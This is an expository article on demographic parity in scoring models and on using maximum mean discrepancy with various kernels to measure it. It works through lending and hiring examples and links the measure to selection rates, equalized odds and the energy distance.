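# Maximum mean discrepancy as a measure of demographic parity

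## Demographic parity, scores and thresholds

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for models that make or inform decisions about people. A model meets it when its output is statistically independent of membership in a protected group, a set of people who share a value of a sensitive attribute such as sex, race or age band. Knowing a person's group then does not help predict the model's output for that person. Few models meet the criterion exactly, so anyone who adopts it needs a way to measure how far a model falls short. One such measure is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions computed from pairwise similarities between individual values. In fairness work, the two distributions are usually those of a model's outputs in two protected groups.

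The most common alternative name for demographic parity is "statistical parity". *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also lists "equal acceptance rate", "group fairness" and "benchmarking".

### From features to a decision

Suppose a bank uses features of each loan applicant, such as income, existing debts and payment history, to decide whom to approve. A model turns these features into a score, a number that here estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. Logistic regression, one of the simplest such models, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products, and maps the sum $z$ to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. An applicant whose weighted sum is 0.85 gets a score of 0.70, and one whose sum is 0.2 gets 0.55. The bank then sets a threshold and approves everyone whose score reaches it. With a threshold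 of 0.6, only the first applicant gets the loan.

A score need not come from machine learning. In the textbook chapter *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of body mass index (weight divided by height squared), with 30 as a possible threshold for flagging diabetes risk.

Many systems put the threshold at 0.5, as *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* notes. If the score is an accurate probability, this threshold minimises the number of errors, which makes sense when both kinds of error are equally bad. For a bank, they are not. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, lending breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8, and that point shifts whenever interest rates or recovery costs change. The decision maker therefore sets the threshold, and can change it without changing the model.

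A bank generally cannot secure parity by deleting the sensitive attribute from the features, because other features correlate with it. *Classification* gives the example of browsing history. A visit to one particular website hardly reveals a person's gender, but many such weak signals together can reveal it with high accuracy. A model can therefore produce different scores for men and women without receiving a column for sex, and the only way to find out whether it does is to compare its outputs for the two groups.

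### Comparing selection rates

The simplest comparison uses decisions. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whose score reaches the threshold. Say that 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the bank, which approves 500 from group A and 350 from group B. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35. Two summaries of the difference are in common use:

- The threshold gap is the absolute difference between the two rates at the stated threshold: 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.
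- The disparate impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher: 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70.

The usual benchmark for the ratio is four-fifths, or 0.8, and the bank falls below it. With 500 approvals in group A, it would need at least 400 in group B, 50 more than it made. The benchmark comes from 1978 US guidelines on hiring and promotion, not lending. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the guidelines, as published by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference can still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. For example, with ten applicants in each group, five approvals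 against three give a ratio of 0.6, and one more approval in the second group raises it to 0.8.

Two lenders can rank differently by gap and by ratio. A lender with selection rates of 0.95 and 0.80 has the same gap as the bank, 0.15, but its ratio is 0.84, which is above the benchmark. A lender with rates of 0.05 and 0.02 has a gap of only 0.03 but a ratio of 0.40. The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. The bank refuses half of group A and 65 percent of group B, so its ratio is 0.70 for approvals and 0.77 for refusals, while the gap is 0.15 for both.

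### Three strengths of demographic parity

Both summaries describe one threshold. The information they omit depends on what "output" means in the definition of demographic parity. The literature uses three meanings, and *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) presents all three together. Here, $S$ is the score and $t$ is a threshold.

- Equal rates at one threshold: $P(S \ge t \mid A) = P(S \ge t \mid B)$ for the particular $t$ in use.
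- Equal mean scores: $E[S \mid A] = E[S \mid B]$.
- Equal score distributions: $P(S \ge t \mid A) = P(S \ge t \mid B)$ for every $t$.

With more than two groups, the same equality has to hold for every pair. Jiang and colleagues call equality of distributions "strong demographic parity". *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) calls equality of means "weak", and *Constrained Reweighting of Distributions* (2023) calls it "demographic parity in expectation".

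The three conditions differ because scores can take many values. If a model returned only 0 or 1, the conditions would be equivalent, because the mean output would be the share of ones, and that share determines the whole distribution.

Equality of distributions implies the other two conditions, but neither of those implies the other. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, give toy examples small enough to check by hand. In one, group A has five members, four with a score of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and group B has six members who all score 0.5. The mean is 0.5 in both groups. The selection rates are another matter:

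| Threshold | Selection rate, group A | Selection rate, group B | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1/5 | 6/6 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1/5 | 0/6 | 0.2 |

At a threshold of 0.5, group B has a large advantage, and at 0.6 the only person selected comes from group A. The two groups' mean scores are still equal. For scores between 0 and 1, a group's mean score equals its selection rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A difference in means is therefore an average of signed differences in selection rates, and differences of opposite sign cancel. Here group A's selection rate is 0.8 lower than group B's for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.2 higher for thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9. Multiplying each difference by the length of its interval gives -0.08 and 0.08, which sum to zero.

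The other toy example has four people, two in each group. Group A's scores are 0.35 and 0.55, and group B's are 0.45 and 0.65. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group is selected, so the gap in selection rates is zero even though the mean scores differ (0.45 and 0.55). At a threshold of 0.6, nobody in group A is selected and one person in group B is, so the gap is 0.5 (the paper mistakenly prints 0.67).

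Researchers often settle for equal means anyway, largely because mean scores are easier to optimise during training than selection rates. A mean score changes smoothly, whereas a decision jumps from 0 to 1 as the score crosses the threshold. Researchers also use means in evaluation. *Understanding Fairness and Prediction Error through Subspace Decomposition and Influence Analysis* (2025) defines its demographic parity gap as a difference in mean predicted probabilities, though it also reports a comparison of the full distributions. That comparison is useful because the cancellation in the toy example also occurs in trained models. When Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data with a penalty on the difference in means, the means for men and women ended up almost equal, but the distributions remained visibly different.

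If two groups have identical score distributions, their selection rates are equal at every threshold. The converse also holds, because the selection rates at all thresholds together determine the distribution. Jiang and colleagues prove that if the absolute gap in selection rates, averaged evenly over all thresholds, is zero, the distributions are the same. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative gaps from cancelling. Identical distributions guarantee equal selection rates only if everyone faces the same threshold, a condition that *Classification* states explicitly. A bank that sets one cut-off for group A and another for group B can produce unequal selection rates from identical distributions.

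### When the whole distribution matters

If a lender's threshold will never change and the score has no other use, demographic parity for the applicants means only equal approval rates at that threshold. Two groups might have quite different scores between 0.1 and 0.3, but with a threshold of 0.6 everyone in that range is refused. A measure that compares whole distributions would still count this difference, even though it changes no decision.

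The threshold often changes, though. Han and colleagues give the example of college admissions, where the cut-off depends on the numbers of places and applicants, which vary from year to year. Ranking also produces a threshold that isn't known in advance. If an employer interviews the twenty highest-scoring candidates, the threshold is the twentieth-highest score, which nobody knows until the applications are in. The EEOC guidelines also distinguish ranking from pass/fail use. Where ranking has the greater adverse impact, evidence that justifies using a selection procedure as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to justify ranking people by it.

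In pricing there may be no threshold. Lee, Antonio and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes*, choose the strong form of parity for work that includes motor insurance, because groups can have identical means but different distributions. For example, if an insurer charges every member of group A 600 euros, half of group B 300 euros and the other half 900, the average premium is the same in both groups, but half of group B pays 50 percent more than anyone in group A.

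Scores also go to people who make the decision themselves, such as loan officers or doctors. Each may have a different idea of what counts as a high score, so an auditor has no single stated threshold at which to compare the groups. Equal score distributions help here, but they don't guarantee equal decision rates. In another example from Han and colleagues, a doctor adjusts the threshold for a diagnosis to the patient's family history. If family histories differ between the groups, the thresholds will differ too, and a gap in diagnosis rates can reappear even though the score distributions are identical.

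All three forms of the criterion also leave out whether the decisions are good, so any measure of demographic parity does too. In a hypothetical case from *Classification*, a company hires at the same rate from two groups but picks carefully in one and carelessly in the other. Demographic parity holds, but the carelessly chosen hires do worse, and their group acquires a bad track record. Other criteria use the actual outcome, for instance by requiring equal error rates across groups, but the recorded outcomes may themselves reflect past injustice.

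### Where the kernel distance came from

MMD began in statistics as a way to solve the two-sample problem, which is to decide whether two samples come from the same distribution. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, gave the standard account, building on papers that members of the group had published since 2006. They had in mind questions such as whether biologists could pool gene-expression data from different laboratories, and did not apply MMD to fairness. It entered fairness research in the mid-2010s, when Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015), in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, used it to remove information about sex or age from a neural network's internal representation of a person. Quadrianto and Sharmanska (2017), in *Recycling Privileged Learning and Distribution Matching for Fairness*, treated demographic parity itself as a two-sample problem,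 with the model's outputs for the two groups as the samples. Other statistics can serve the same purpose, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the Mann–Whitney, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein statistics among those that earlier researchers applied to model predictions. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) compares a new method with four "widely used" fairness methods, including MMD.

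## How maximum mean discrepancy is defined and what zero means

In Han and colleagues' toy example, group A has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, while all scores in group B are 0.5. Both groups have a mean score of 0.5, but the mean of the squared scores is 0.29 in group A and 0.25 in group B. Maximum mean discrepancy extends this comparison to the averages of many functions of the score and combines the differences into one number.

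### From scores to average feature vectors

A feature map $\varphi$ turns a score into a list of numbers, called features. With $\varphi(s) = (s, s^2)$, a score of 0.4 becomes (0.4, 0.16). Averaging each feature over a group gives the group's average feature vector, which is (0.5, 0.29) for group A and (0.5, 0.25) for group B. The distance between these two vectors is 0.04, which is the MMD for this two-feature map.

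Longer lists of features capture more kinds of difference, but they soon become impractical to write out. A kernel avoids writing them out. It is a function $k(s,t)$ that takes two scores and returns the inner product of their feature vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching features. For the map above, $k(s,t) = st + s^2t^2$.

The Gaussian kernel, $k(s,t) = \exp(-(s-t)^2/(2\sigma^2))$, measures the similarity between two scores $s$ and $t$. It equals 1 when the scores are the same and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the similarity is 0.61 between scores of 0.4 and 0.5, and 0.0003 between scores of 0.5 and 0.9.

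Not every measure of similarity is an inner product of features. A kernel has to be symmetric and positive definite, which means that for any scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and any real weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$,

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(s_i, s_j) \ge 0.$$

An inner product of features always passes this test, because the sum is then the squared length of the vector $\sum_i a_i \varphi(s_i)$. Conversely, every positive definite function has a feature map, although the list of features may be infinite. For the Gaussian kernel, expanding the exponential as a power series gives the features explicitly:

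$$\varphi_n(s) = e^{-s^2/(2\sigma^2)}\, \frac{(s/\sigma)^n}{\sqrt{n!}}, \qquad n = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

Each feature is a power of the score multiplied by a constant and by a damping factor that all the features share. The features don't have to be calculated, because the kernel gives their inner products.

A group's average feature vector also has the name "mean embedding". Let $S$ be the score of a random member of group A and $T$ the score of a random member of group B. The mean embeddings are $\mu_A = E\,\varphi(S)$ and $\mu_B = E\,\varphi(T)$, and MMD is the distance between them, $\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert$. Squaring this distance and multiplying out gives

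$$\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2 = \langle \mu_A, \mu_A \rangle + \langle \mu_B, \mu_B \rangle - 2\langle \mu_A, \mu_B \rangle.$$

The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and those are kernel values. The features therefore drop out:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E\,k(S,S') + E\,k(T,T') - 2\,E\,k(S,T).$$

Here $S'$ is the score of a second member of group A, drawn independently of the first, and $T'$ is defined the same way for group B. Squared MMD is the average similarity within group A, plus the average similarity within group B, minus twice the average similarity between the groups.

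For the toy example, take the Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.1$ and treat the eleven people as the whole populations.

- Two random draws from group A give the same score with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Otherwise the scores are 0.4 and 0.9, whose similarity is practically zero. The average similarity is 0.68.
- Everyone in group B has the same score, so the average similarity is 1.
- Between the groups, the average similarity is 0.8 × 0.607 + 0.2 × 0.0003 = 0.485.

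Squared MMD is therefore 0.68 + 1 − 0.97 = 0.71, and MMD is 0.84. With this kernel, MMD cannot exceed $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. It approaches that limit when all members of each group share a single score and the two groups' scores are far apart.

### The largest difference in group averages

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition. A kernel defines a class of functions of the score, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This class contains every weighted combination of the kernel's features, $f(s) = \sum_n c_n \varphi_n(s)$, whose vector of weights has finite length. The size of a function, $\lVert f \rVert$, is the length of the shortest vector of weights that produces it, and the functions of size at most 1 form the kernel's unit ball.

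The average of $f$ over group A is the inner product of its weights with $\mu_A$. The difference between the two groups' averages is therefore the inner product of the weights with $\mu_A - \mu_B$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths. For a function in the unit ball, the difference is thus at most $\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert$, and it reaches that value when the weights point in the same direction as $\mu_A - \mu_B$. Hence

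$$\mathrm{MMD} = \max_{\lVert f \rVert \le 1} \big( E f(S) - E f(T) \big).$$

Gretton and colleagues start from this definition and derive the distance between mean embeddings from it. The limit on size is needed because doubling a function doubles the difference in its averages. For the Gaussian kernel, a function in the unit ball stays between −1 and 1, and its slope never exceeds $1/\sigma$.

Other classes of functions give other distances. The general name for a distance of this form, the largest absolute difference in averages over a class of functions, is "integral probability metric". Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022), in *Metrizing Fairness*, set out several that can measure departures from demographic parity, including these:

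| Distance | Functions over which it takes the maximum |
|---|---|
| Kolmogorov distance | Steps between 0 and 1 at a single score |
| Wasserstein distance | Functions whose slope is at most 1 |
| Total variation distance | Functions with values between 0 and 1 |
| MMD | The kernel's unit ball |

The energy distance compares cumulative distribution functions, and its square root is, up to a constant factor, an MMD with a particular kernel.

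The three-term formula gives the maximum directly, so computing MMD doesn't require a search for the best function. Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, contrast this with other function classes, such as the one used for the Wasserstein distance, where the calculation is less straightforward. This advantage is small for a single score, because the Kolmogorov and Wasserstein distances are also easy to compute in one dimension. It matters more when a model's output or internal representation has many dimensions.

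### The witness function

The function that attains the maximum is the witness function. Up to a constant, it is the difference between the two mean embeddings. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026), a paper on anomaly detection, uses the unscaled version, which at a score $u$ is

$$w(u) = E\,k(S,u) - E\,k(T,u).$$

This is the average similarity of group A's scores to $u$, minus the average similarity of group B's scores to $u$. It is positive where group A's scores are more concentrated and negative where group B's are.

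In the toy example, $w$ is 0.193 at a score of 0.4, −0.515 at 0.5 and 0.200 at 0.9. Its average is 0.195 in group A and −0.515 in group B, and the difference, 0.71, is the squared MMD. Dividing $w$ by MMD gives it size 1, and the difference becomes MMD itself, 0.84. A plot of $w$ would show an auditor that group B receives middling scores more often and group A receives lower and higher scores more often, which can't be learned from the MMD alone.

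Gretton and colleagues give a less extreme example, comparing a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution that has the same mean and variance. The witness function is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

*Two-sample Statistics Based on Anisotropic Kernels* (2017) points out that the witness function does not estimate the difference between the two densities. The kernel spreads each person's score over nearby values, and nearby scores from the two groups partly cancel. In the toy example, $w$ peaks at a score of about 0.33, which nobody has. An auditor can use the function to find the region where the groups differ, but still has to count the people there.

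It also matters whether a report gives MMD or its square. Suppose a model's scores for 90 percent of group A have the same distribution as group B's, and the other 10 percent get unusual scores. The witness function and MMD are then a tenth of what they would be if everyone in group A had scores like that 10 percent, but squared MMD is a hundredth. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) notes the same difference in scaling for a small contaminated fraction of a population. A squared value close to zero can therefore occur even when a minority within the group is scored very differently.

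### Which kernels make zero mean parity

If two groups have identical score distributions, MMD is zero with any kernel. With some kernels, it can also be zero when the distributions differ. A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The linear kernel, $k(s,t) = st$, is not characteristic. Its only feature is the score itself, so MMD reduces to the absolute difference in means, which is zero in the toy example. An MMD of zero with a linear kernel shows only that the mean scores are equal.

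Adding the square of the score lets MMD detect more differences between groups, but not all of them. The polynomial kernel of degree two, $k(s,t) = (1+st)^2$, has the features 1, $\sqrt{2}\,s$ and $s^2$. Its MMD is zero whenever the means and variances agree, as Gretton and colleagues note. For example, suppose half of group A scores 0.4 and half scores 0.6, while three quarters of group B score 0.5, one eighth score 0.3 and one eighth score 0.7. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01, so this kernel gives zero. But a threshold of 0.6 selects half of group A and only 12.5 percent of group B. The Gaussian kernel with $\sigma = 0.1$ gives an MMD of 0.38.

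The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because its features include every power of the score. For scores between 0 and 1, combinations of these features can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. If the groups have the same average for every feature, they also have the same average for every continuous function, so their distributions are identical.

Sriperumbudur and colleagues give a test that covers many kernels at once. It applies to bounded, continuous kernels on the real line that depend only on the difference $s - t$, and it uses the fact that the averages of $\cos(\omega s)$ and $\sin(\omega s)$ at all frequencies $\omega$ determine a distribution. Writing the two waves together as $e^{i\omega s}$, they show that

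$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \int \big| E\,e^{i\omega S} - E\,e^{i\omega T} \big|^2 \, d\Lambda(\omega),$$

where $\Lambda$ is a set of non-negative weights that the kernel determines. The kernel is characteristic exactly when these weights leave no interval of frequencies uncovered. The Gaussian kernel passes, since its weights are proportional to $e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$, which is positive at every frequency. The Laplacian kernel, $\exp(-|s-t|/\sigma)$, also passes.

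A small MMD is weaker evidence that two distributions are equal than an MMD of zero. The Gaussian weights in the formula are positive everywhere but shrink quickly as the frequency rises, so differences that alternate rapidly along the score scale contribute little. The bandwidth determines which differences are down-weighted in this way. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of characteristic kernels, two different distributions can have an arbitrarily small MMD.

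Rychener and colleagues state that all the distances they list are zero only at perfect parity. For MMD, this requires a characteristic kernel, which their definition doesn't mention.

### More than two groups

With more than two groups, an analyst can compute MMD for every pair and report the largest value or an average. Five age bands give ten pairs. Comparing each band with the pool of all applicants takes only five calculations, but the pool includes the group itself, which reduces the distance for large groups. If group A makes up 90 percent of applicants and group B the rest, A's distance from the pool is a tenth of the MMD between A and B, and B's is nine tenths.

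A related measure covers all the groups in one number. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures the dependence between two variables, here the score and the sensitive attribute. As *Bayesian Learning of Kernel Embeddings* (2016) explains, it is the squared distance between the embedding of the pairs as they occur and the embedding they would have if the two variables were independent. It is thus a squared MMD between two distributions of pairs. It needs a kernel for the attribute as well as one for the score. If the attribute's kernel is 1 for two people in the same group and 0 otherwise, HSIC becomes

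$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \sum_g p_g^2 \,\lVert \mu_g - \mu_{\text{pool}} \rVert^2,$$

where $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of the applicants. With two groups, this equals $2p^2(1-p)^2$ times the squared MMD between them, where $p$ is the share of either group. HSIC and MMD are then zero in the same cases, but HSIC also depends on the sizes of the groups. For the same MMD, a 90–10 split gives an HSIC about an eighth as large as a 50–50 split. A developer who uses HSIC as a fairness penalty with this kernel therefore puts less pressure on disparities that affect a small minority.

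HSIC has the advantage that it also works with attributes that are not categories, such as age in years, and with several attributes together. For this reason, Pérez-Suay, Laparra and colleagues (2017) use it as a fairness penalty for regression in *Fair Kernel Learning*. In their linear version, the penalty is zero whenever the predictions and the attributes are uncorrelated, even if they are dependent in some other way. Their nonlinear version applies a kernel to the attributes but leaves the predictions untransformed in the penalty. If the attribute is sex, this penalty is zero whenever men and women have the same mean prediction. As with MMD, what a zero guarantees depends on the kernel applied to the predictions.

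### Test functions as utility functions

Rychener and colleagues propose an ethical interpretation of MMD's definition as a maximum over functions. They treat each function in the class as a utility function, which gives a person's satisfaction with each possible score. The function's average over a group is the group's expected utility. They ask the reader to imagine judging a model before birth, without knowing their own features, group or preferences. The model is fair to within $\varepsilon$ if the two groups' expected utilities differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every utility function in the class. This holds exactly when the corresponding integral probability metric is at most $\varepsilon$. An MMD of 0.84 therefore means that the largest gap between the groups' expected utilities, over all utility functions in the kernel's unit ball, is 0.84.

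The paper concludes that there is no objective reason to prefer the Kolmogorov distance to other integral probability metrics. But some classes of functions make more plausible utilities than others. If the score determines a salary or a loan, a higher score is better, so a sensible utility function never falls as the score rises. The Gaussian kernel's unit ball contains some functions that never fall between 0 and 1, such as $k(1,u)$, but it also contains many that rise and fall, and the witness function is often one of them. In the toy example, the witness function rises until a score of about 0.33, falls until about 0.55 and then rises again until about 0.9. An applicant with this utility function would rather score 0.33 than 0.55. The gap of 0.84 is a real difference between the distributions, but it does not measure how much worse off any ordinary loan applicant would expect to be.

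The step functions behind the Kolmogorov distance are easier to defend for decisions with a cut-off, because each one describes an applicant who cares only whether the score reaches a threshold. For other outputs, a utility that peaks in the middle can make sense. If a model recommends a drug dose, both too little and too much are harmful. But the right dose differs from patient to patient, and a utility that depends only on the dose cannot reflect this.

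These doubts apply to the size of a positive MMD, not to the meaning of zero. With a characteristic kernel, an MMD of zero means that the two distributions are identical, so every utility function that depends only on the score has the same average in both groups. MMD does not measure whether the scores within each group go to the right people.

### Is parity a good goal?

Rychener and colleagues give an example in which enforcing parity makes a model less accurate and, in their view, no fairer. An employer wants to predict job candidates' skill on a scale from 0 to 1 and will use the predictions to set salaries. The model's inputs are each candidate's university grades, also scaled from 0 to 1, and whether the candidate is over 40. Skill equals grades for younger candidates and work experience for older ones. Older candidates' work experience is unrelated to their grades and is not an input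 to the model. Grades and experience are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, so skill has the same distribution in both age groups.

Without a fairness constraint, the model with the smallest squared error gives each younger candidate a score equal to their grades and gives every older candidate 0.5. The score distributions are very different, and MMD with a characteristic kernel is positive. Under exact parity, an optimal model uses the same formula for everyone,

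$$\tfrac{1}{2} + p\,(\text{grades} - \tfrac{1}{2}),$$

where $p$ is the proportion of younger candidates. MMD is now zero. If the age groups are equally large, the scores in both run evenly from 0.25 to 0.75. But an older candidate's score now depends on grades that have nothing to do with their skill, so their salary is in effect the result of a lottery. A model that gave the highest scores to the older candidates with the worst grades would satisfy parity equally well and have the same error.

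Parity also makes the predictions less accurate here. The mean squared error rises from $(1-p)/12$ to $(1-p)(1+p)/12$, a 50 percent increase when the groups are equally large. (The paper prints a different formula for the second error. It cannot be right, because it gives a larger error than predicting 0.5 for everyone.) The underlying problem is that the employer doesn't measure work experience. If it did, the model could predict everyone's skill exactly, and parity would follow without a constraint.

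A second example from the same paper supports parity. A model has to accept or reject people from two equally large groups, using one feature that is either 0 or 1, together with group membership. The feature is equally common in both groups. The true success probability is 0.3 for people with feature 0 and 0.7 for people with feature 1, whatever their group. The training labels, however, are biased:

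| | Feature 0 | Feature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability, both groups | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recorded success rate, group A | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Recorded success rate, group B | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model that fits the recorded labels best accepts people from group A with feature 1 and rejects everyone else, including all of group B. Its error rate is 0.35 on the recorded labels but 0.4 on the true outcomes. The paper's parity solution is to accept everyone with feature 1. This raises the error on the recorded labels to 0.4 and lowers the error on the true outcomes to 0.3. An evaluation that used only the recorded labels would therefore show parity reducing accuracy, although the decisions had become more accurate.

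Parity alone does not guarantee this improvement. A rule that selects people with feature 1 in group A and people with feature 0 in group B also accepts half of each group. It has the same error on the recorded labels, 0.4, because group B's labels contain no information about the feature. Its error on the true outcomes is 0.5, which is worse than without the constraint. To choose between the two rules, a developer needs to know from some other source that the feature means the same thing in both groups. In this example, hiding group membership from the model would be enough. The best rule based on the feature alone is to accept people with feature 1, and it satisfies parity because the feature is equally common in both groups.

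Rychener and colleagues also give a condition under which parity does not conflict with accuracy. The best prediction that the available features allow for each person can be expressed as a probability for each possible outcome. If these probabilities have the same distribution in both groups, and the most accurate model is unique, that model satisfies parity. Requiring parity then means requiring a property that the ideal model is known to have, which can help when the labels are biased or the data are limited.

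Equal success rates do not guarantee this condition. In another of the paper's examples, half of each group succeeds. In one group, 80 percent of people have a success probability of 0.55 and the rest have 0.3. In the other, 80 percent have 0.4 and the rest have 0.9. The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a probability above one half, which is 80 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second. The case for parity therefore depends on a belief about what the features reveal in each group, and measuring MMD between the scores cannot test that belief.

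### Conditioning on the true outcome

Parity can also rule out a perfect model. Suppose 70 percent of applicants in group A and 50 percent in group B would repay a loan. A model that gives a score of 1 to applicants who would repay and 0 to the rest makes no mistakes, but it selects 70 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B.

Other fairness criteria avoid this by comparing people who have the same outcome. "Equal opportunity" requires the scores of people with the good outcome, here the repayers, to have the same distribution in both groups. "Equalized odds" requires this for the defaulters too. An analyst can measure either criterion with the same three-term MMD formula, applied to the repayers in each group and, for equalized odds, also to the defaulters. Rychener and colleagues show that their training method extends to both criteria in the same way.

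Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, combine the two comparisons into one number. They define it for a model's internal representation of a person, but it works equally well for scores. Let $\mu_A^1$ and $\mu_A^0$ be the mean embeddings of the repayers and defaulters in group A, with the same notation for group B, and let $r$ be the share of group A that repays. The measure is

$$\mathrm{EO}_k = \big\lVert\, r\,(\mu_A^1 - \mu_B^1) + (1-r)\,(\mu_A^0 - \mu_B^0) \,\big\rVert.$$

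This is the MMD between group A and group B reweighted to have group A's repayment rate. If the two rates are already equal, it is the ordinary MMD between the groups.

The formula adds the two differences before taking the length, so they can cancel. Suppose half of each group repays. In group A, repayers score 0.8 and defaulters 0.4, while in group B, repayers score 0.4 and defaulters 0.8. $\mathrm{EO}_k$ is zero, even though group B's repayers receive the same scores as group A's defaulters. A value of zero therefore does not establish equalized odds. With a characteristic kernel, equalized odds holds exactly when each difference is zero, a condition Ni and Huo state just before they introduce the combined measure. An auditor can avoid the problem by reporting separate MMDs for repayers and defaulters.

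The measure is more useful for showing how equalized odds conflicts with parity. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the two repayment rates. Ni and Huo prove a bound that, for scores, takes the form

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B) \ge |r_A - r_B| \cdot \mathrm{MMD}(\text{repayers}, \text{defaulters in } B) - \mathrm{EO}_k.$$

When $\mathrm{EO}_k$ is zero, the two sides are equal. For the perfect model above, with a narrow Gaussian kernel, the MMD between repayers and defaulters is about 1.41 and the repayment rates differ by 0.2, so the MMD between the groups is about 0.28. The MMD between the groups and $\mathrm{EO}_k$ can both be zero only if repayers and defaulters in group B have the same distribution of scores, which would make the model useless for that group. Ni and Huo conclude that their measure is the better choice whenever outcome rates differ between groups, since a perfect model satisfies it.

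That conclusion assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. In the example with biased labels, group B's recorded outcomes are unrelated to the feature, so any rule based on the feature accepts recorded successes and recorded failures in group B at the same rate. Equalized odds then requires these rates to be equal in group A too, although the feature is informative there. The rule that meets this requirement with the fewest errors on the recorded labels rejects everybody. Its error rate on the true outcomes is 0.5, compared with 0.3 for the parity rule that accepts people with feature 1.

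## How the distance relates to selection rates at a threshold

Audits usually report selection rates, which are hard to compare with an MMD of 0.84. For one family of kernels, squared MMD exactly equals a weighted sum, over thresholds, of the squared difference between the groups' selection rates.

### Decisions as features

A score determines a decision at every threshold. With thresholds of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a score of 0.5 becomes the feature vector (1, 1, 0), because it reaches 0.4 and 0.5 but not 0.6. Averaging these vectors over a group gives the group's selection rate at each threshold. In Han and colleagues' toy example of eleven people, the average vectors are (1, 0.2, 0.2) for group A and (1, 1, 0) for group B. The squared distance between them is 0² + 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the groups' selection rates.

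The same idea works for all thresholds at once. Give each threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1 a weight $w(\tau) \ge 0$, and define

$$k(s,t) = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\, 1[s \ge \tau]\, 1[t \ge \tau]\, d\tau,$$

where $1[s \ge \tau]$ is 1 if the score $s$ reaches $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The similarity of two scores is thus the total weight of the thresholds that both of them reach. This function is positive definite, because

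$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\, k(s_i,s_j) = \int_0^1 w(\tau) \Big( \sum_i a_i\, 1[s_i \ge \tau] \Big)^2 d\tau \ge 0.$$

Write $R_A(\tau)$ and $R_B(\tau)$ for the two groups' selection rates at threshold $\tau$. Two independent members of group A both reach $\tau$ with probability $R_A(\tau)^2$, so the average similarity within group A is $\int w R_A^2$. In the same way, it is $\int w R_B^2$ within group B and $\int w R_A R_B$ between the groups. Putting these into the three-term formula for MMD gives

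$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \int_0^1 w(\tau)\, \big( R_A(\tau) - R_B(\tau) \big)^2\, d\tau.$$

If the weights integrate to 1, squared MMD is the average squared gap between the groups' selection rates at a threshold drawn at random according to the weights. MMD is then the root mean square gap, so it has the same units as a selection rate and cannot exceed 1.

### Choosing the weights

If every threshold has weight 1, the kernel is the length of the interval of thresholds at or below both scores, so $k(s,t) = \min(s,t)$. In the eleven-person example, the gap in selection rates is 0.8 over an interval of length 0.1 and 0.2 over an interval of length 0.4. Squared MMD is therefore $0.8^2 \times 0.1 + 0.2^2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$, and MMD is about 0.28.

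This uniform-weight kernel leads to the energy distance, which statisticians usually define through average distances between scores:

$$2E|S-T| - E|S-S'| - E|T-T'|.$$

Substituting the identity $\min(s,t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(s + t - |s-t|)$ into the three-term formula cancels the terms in $s$ alone and $t$ alone, leaving half the energy distance. The energy distance is therefore twice the integrated squared gap, which is also called the Cramér distance.

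At the other extreme, all the weight can sit on a single threshold. The integral then reduces to one term, so MMD equals the gap in selection rates at that threshold. A lender with two fixed cut-offs, such as 0.6 for a loan and 0.8 for a lower interest rate, could put half the weight on each. Squared MMD would then be the average of the two squared gaps.

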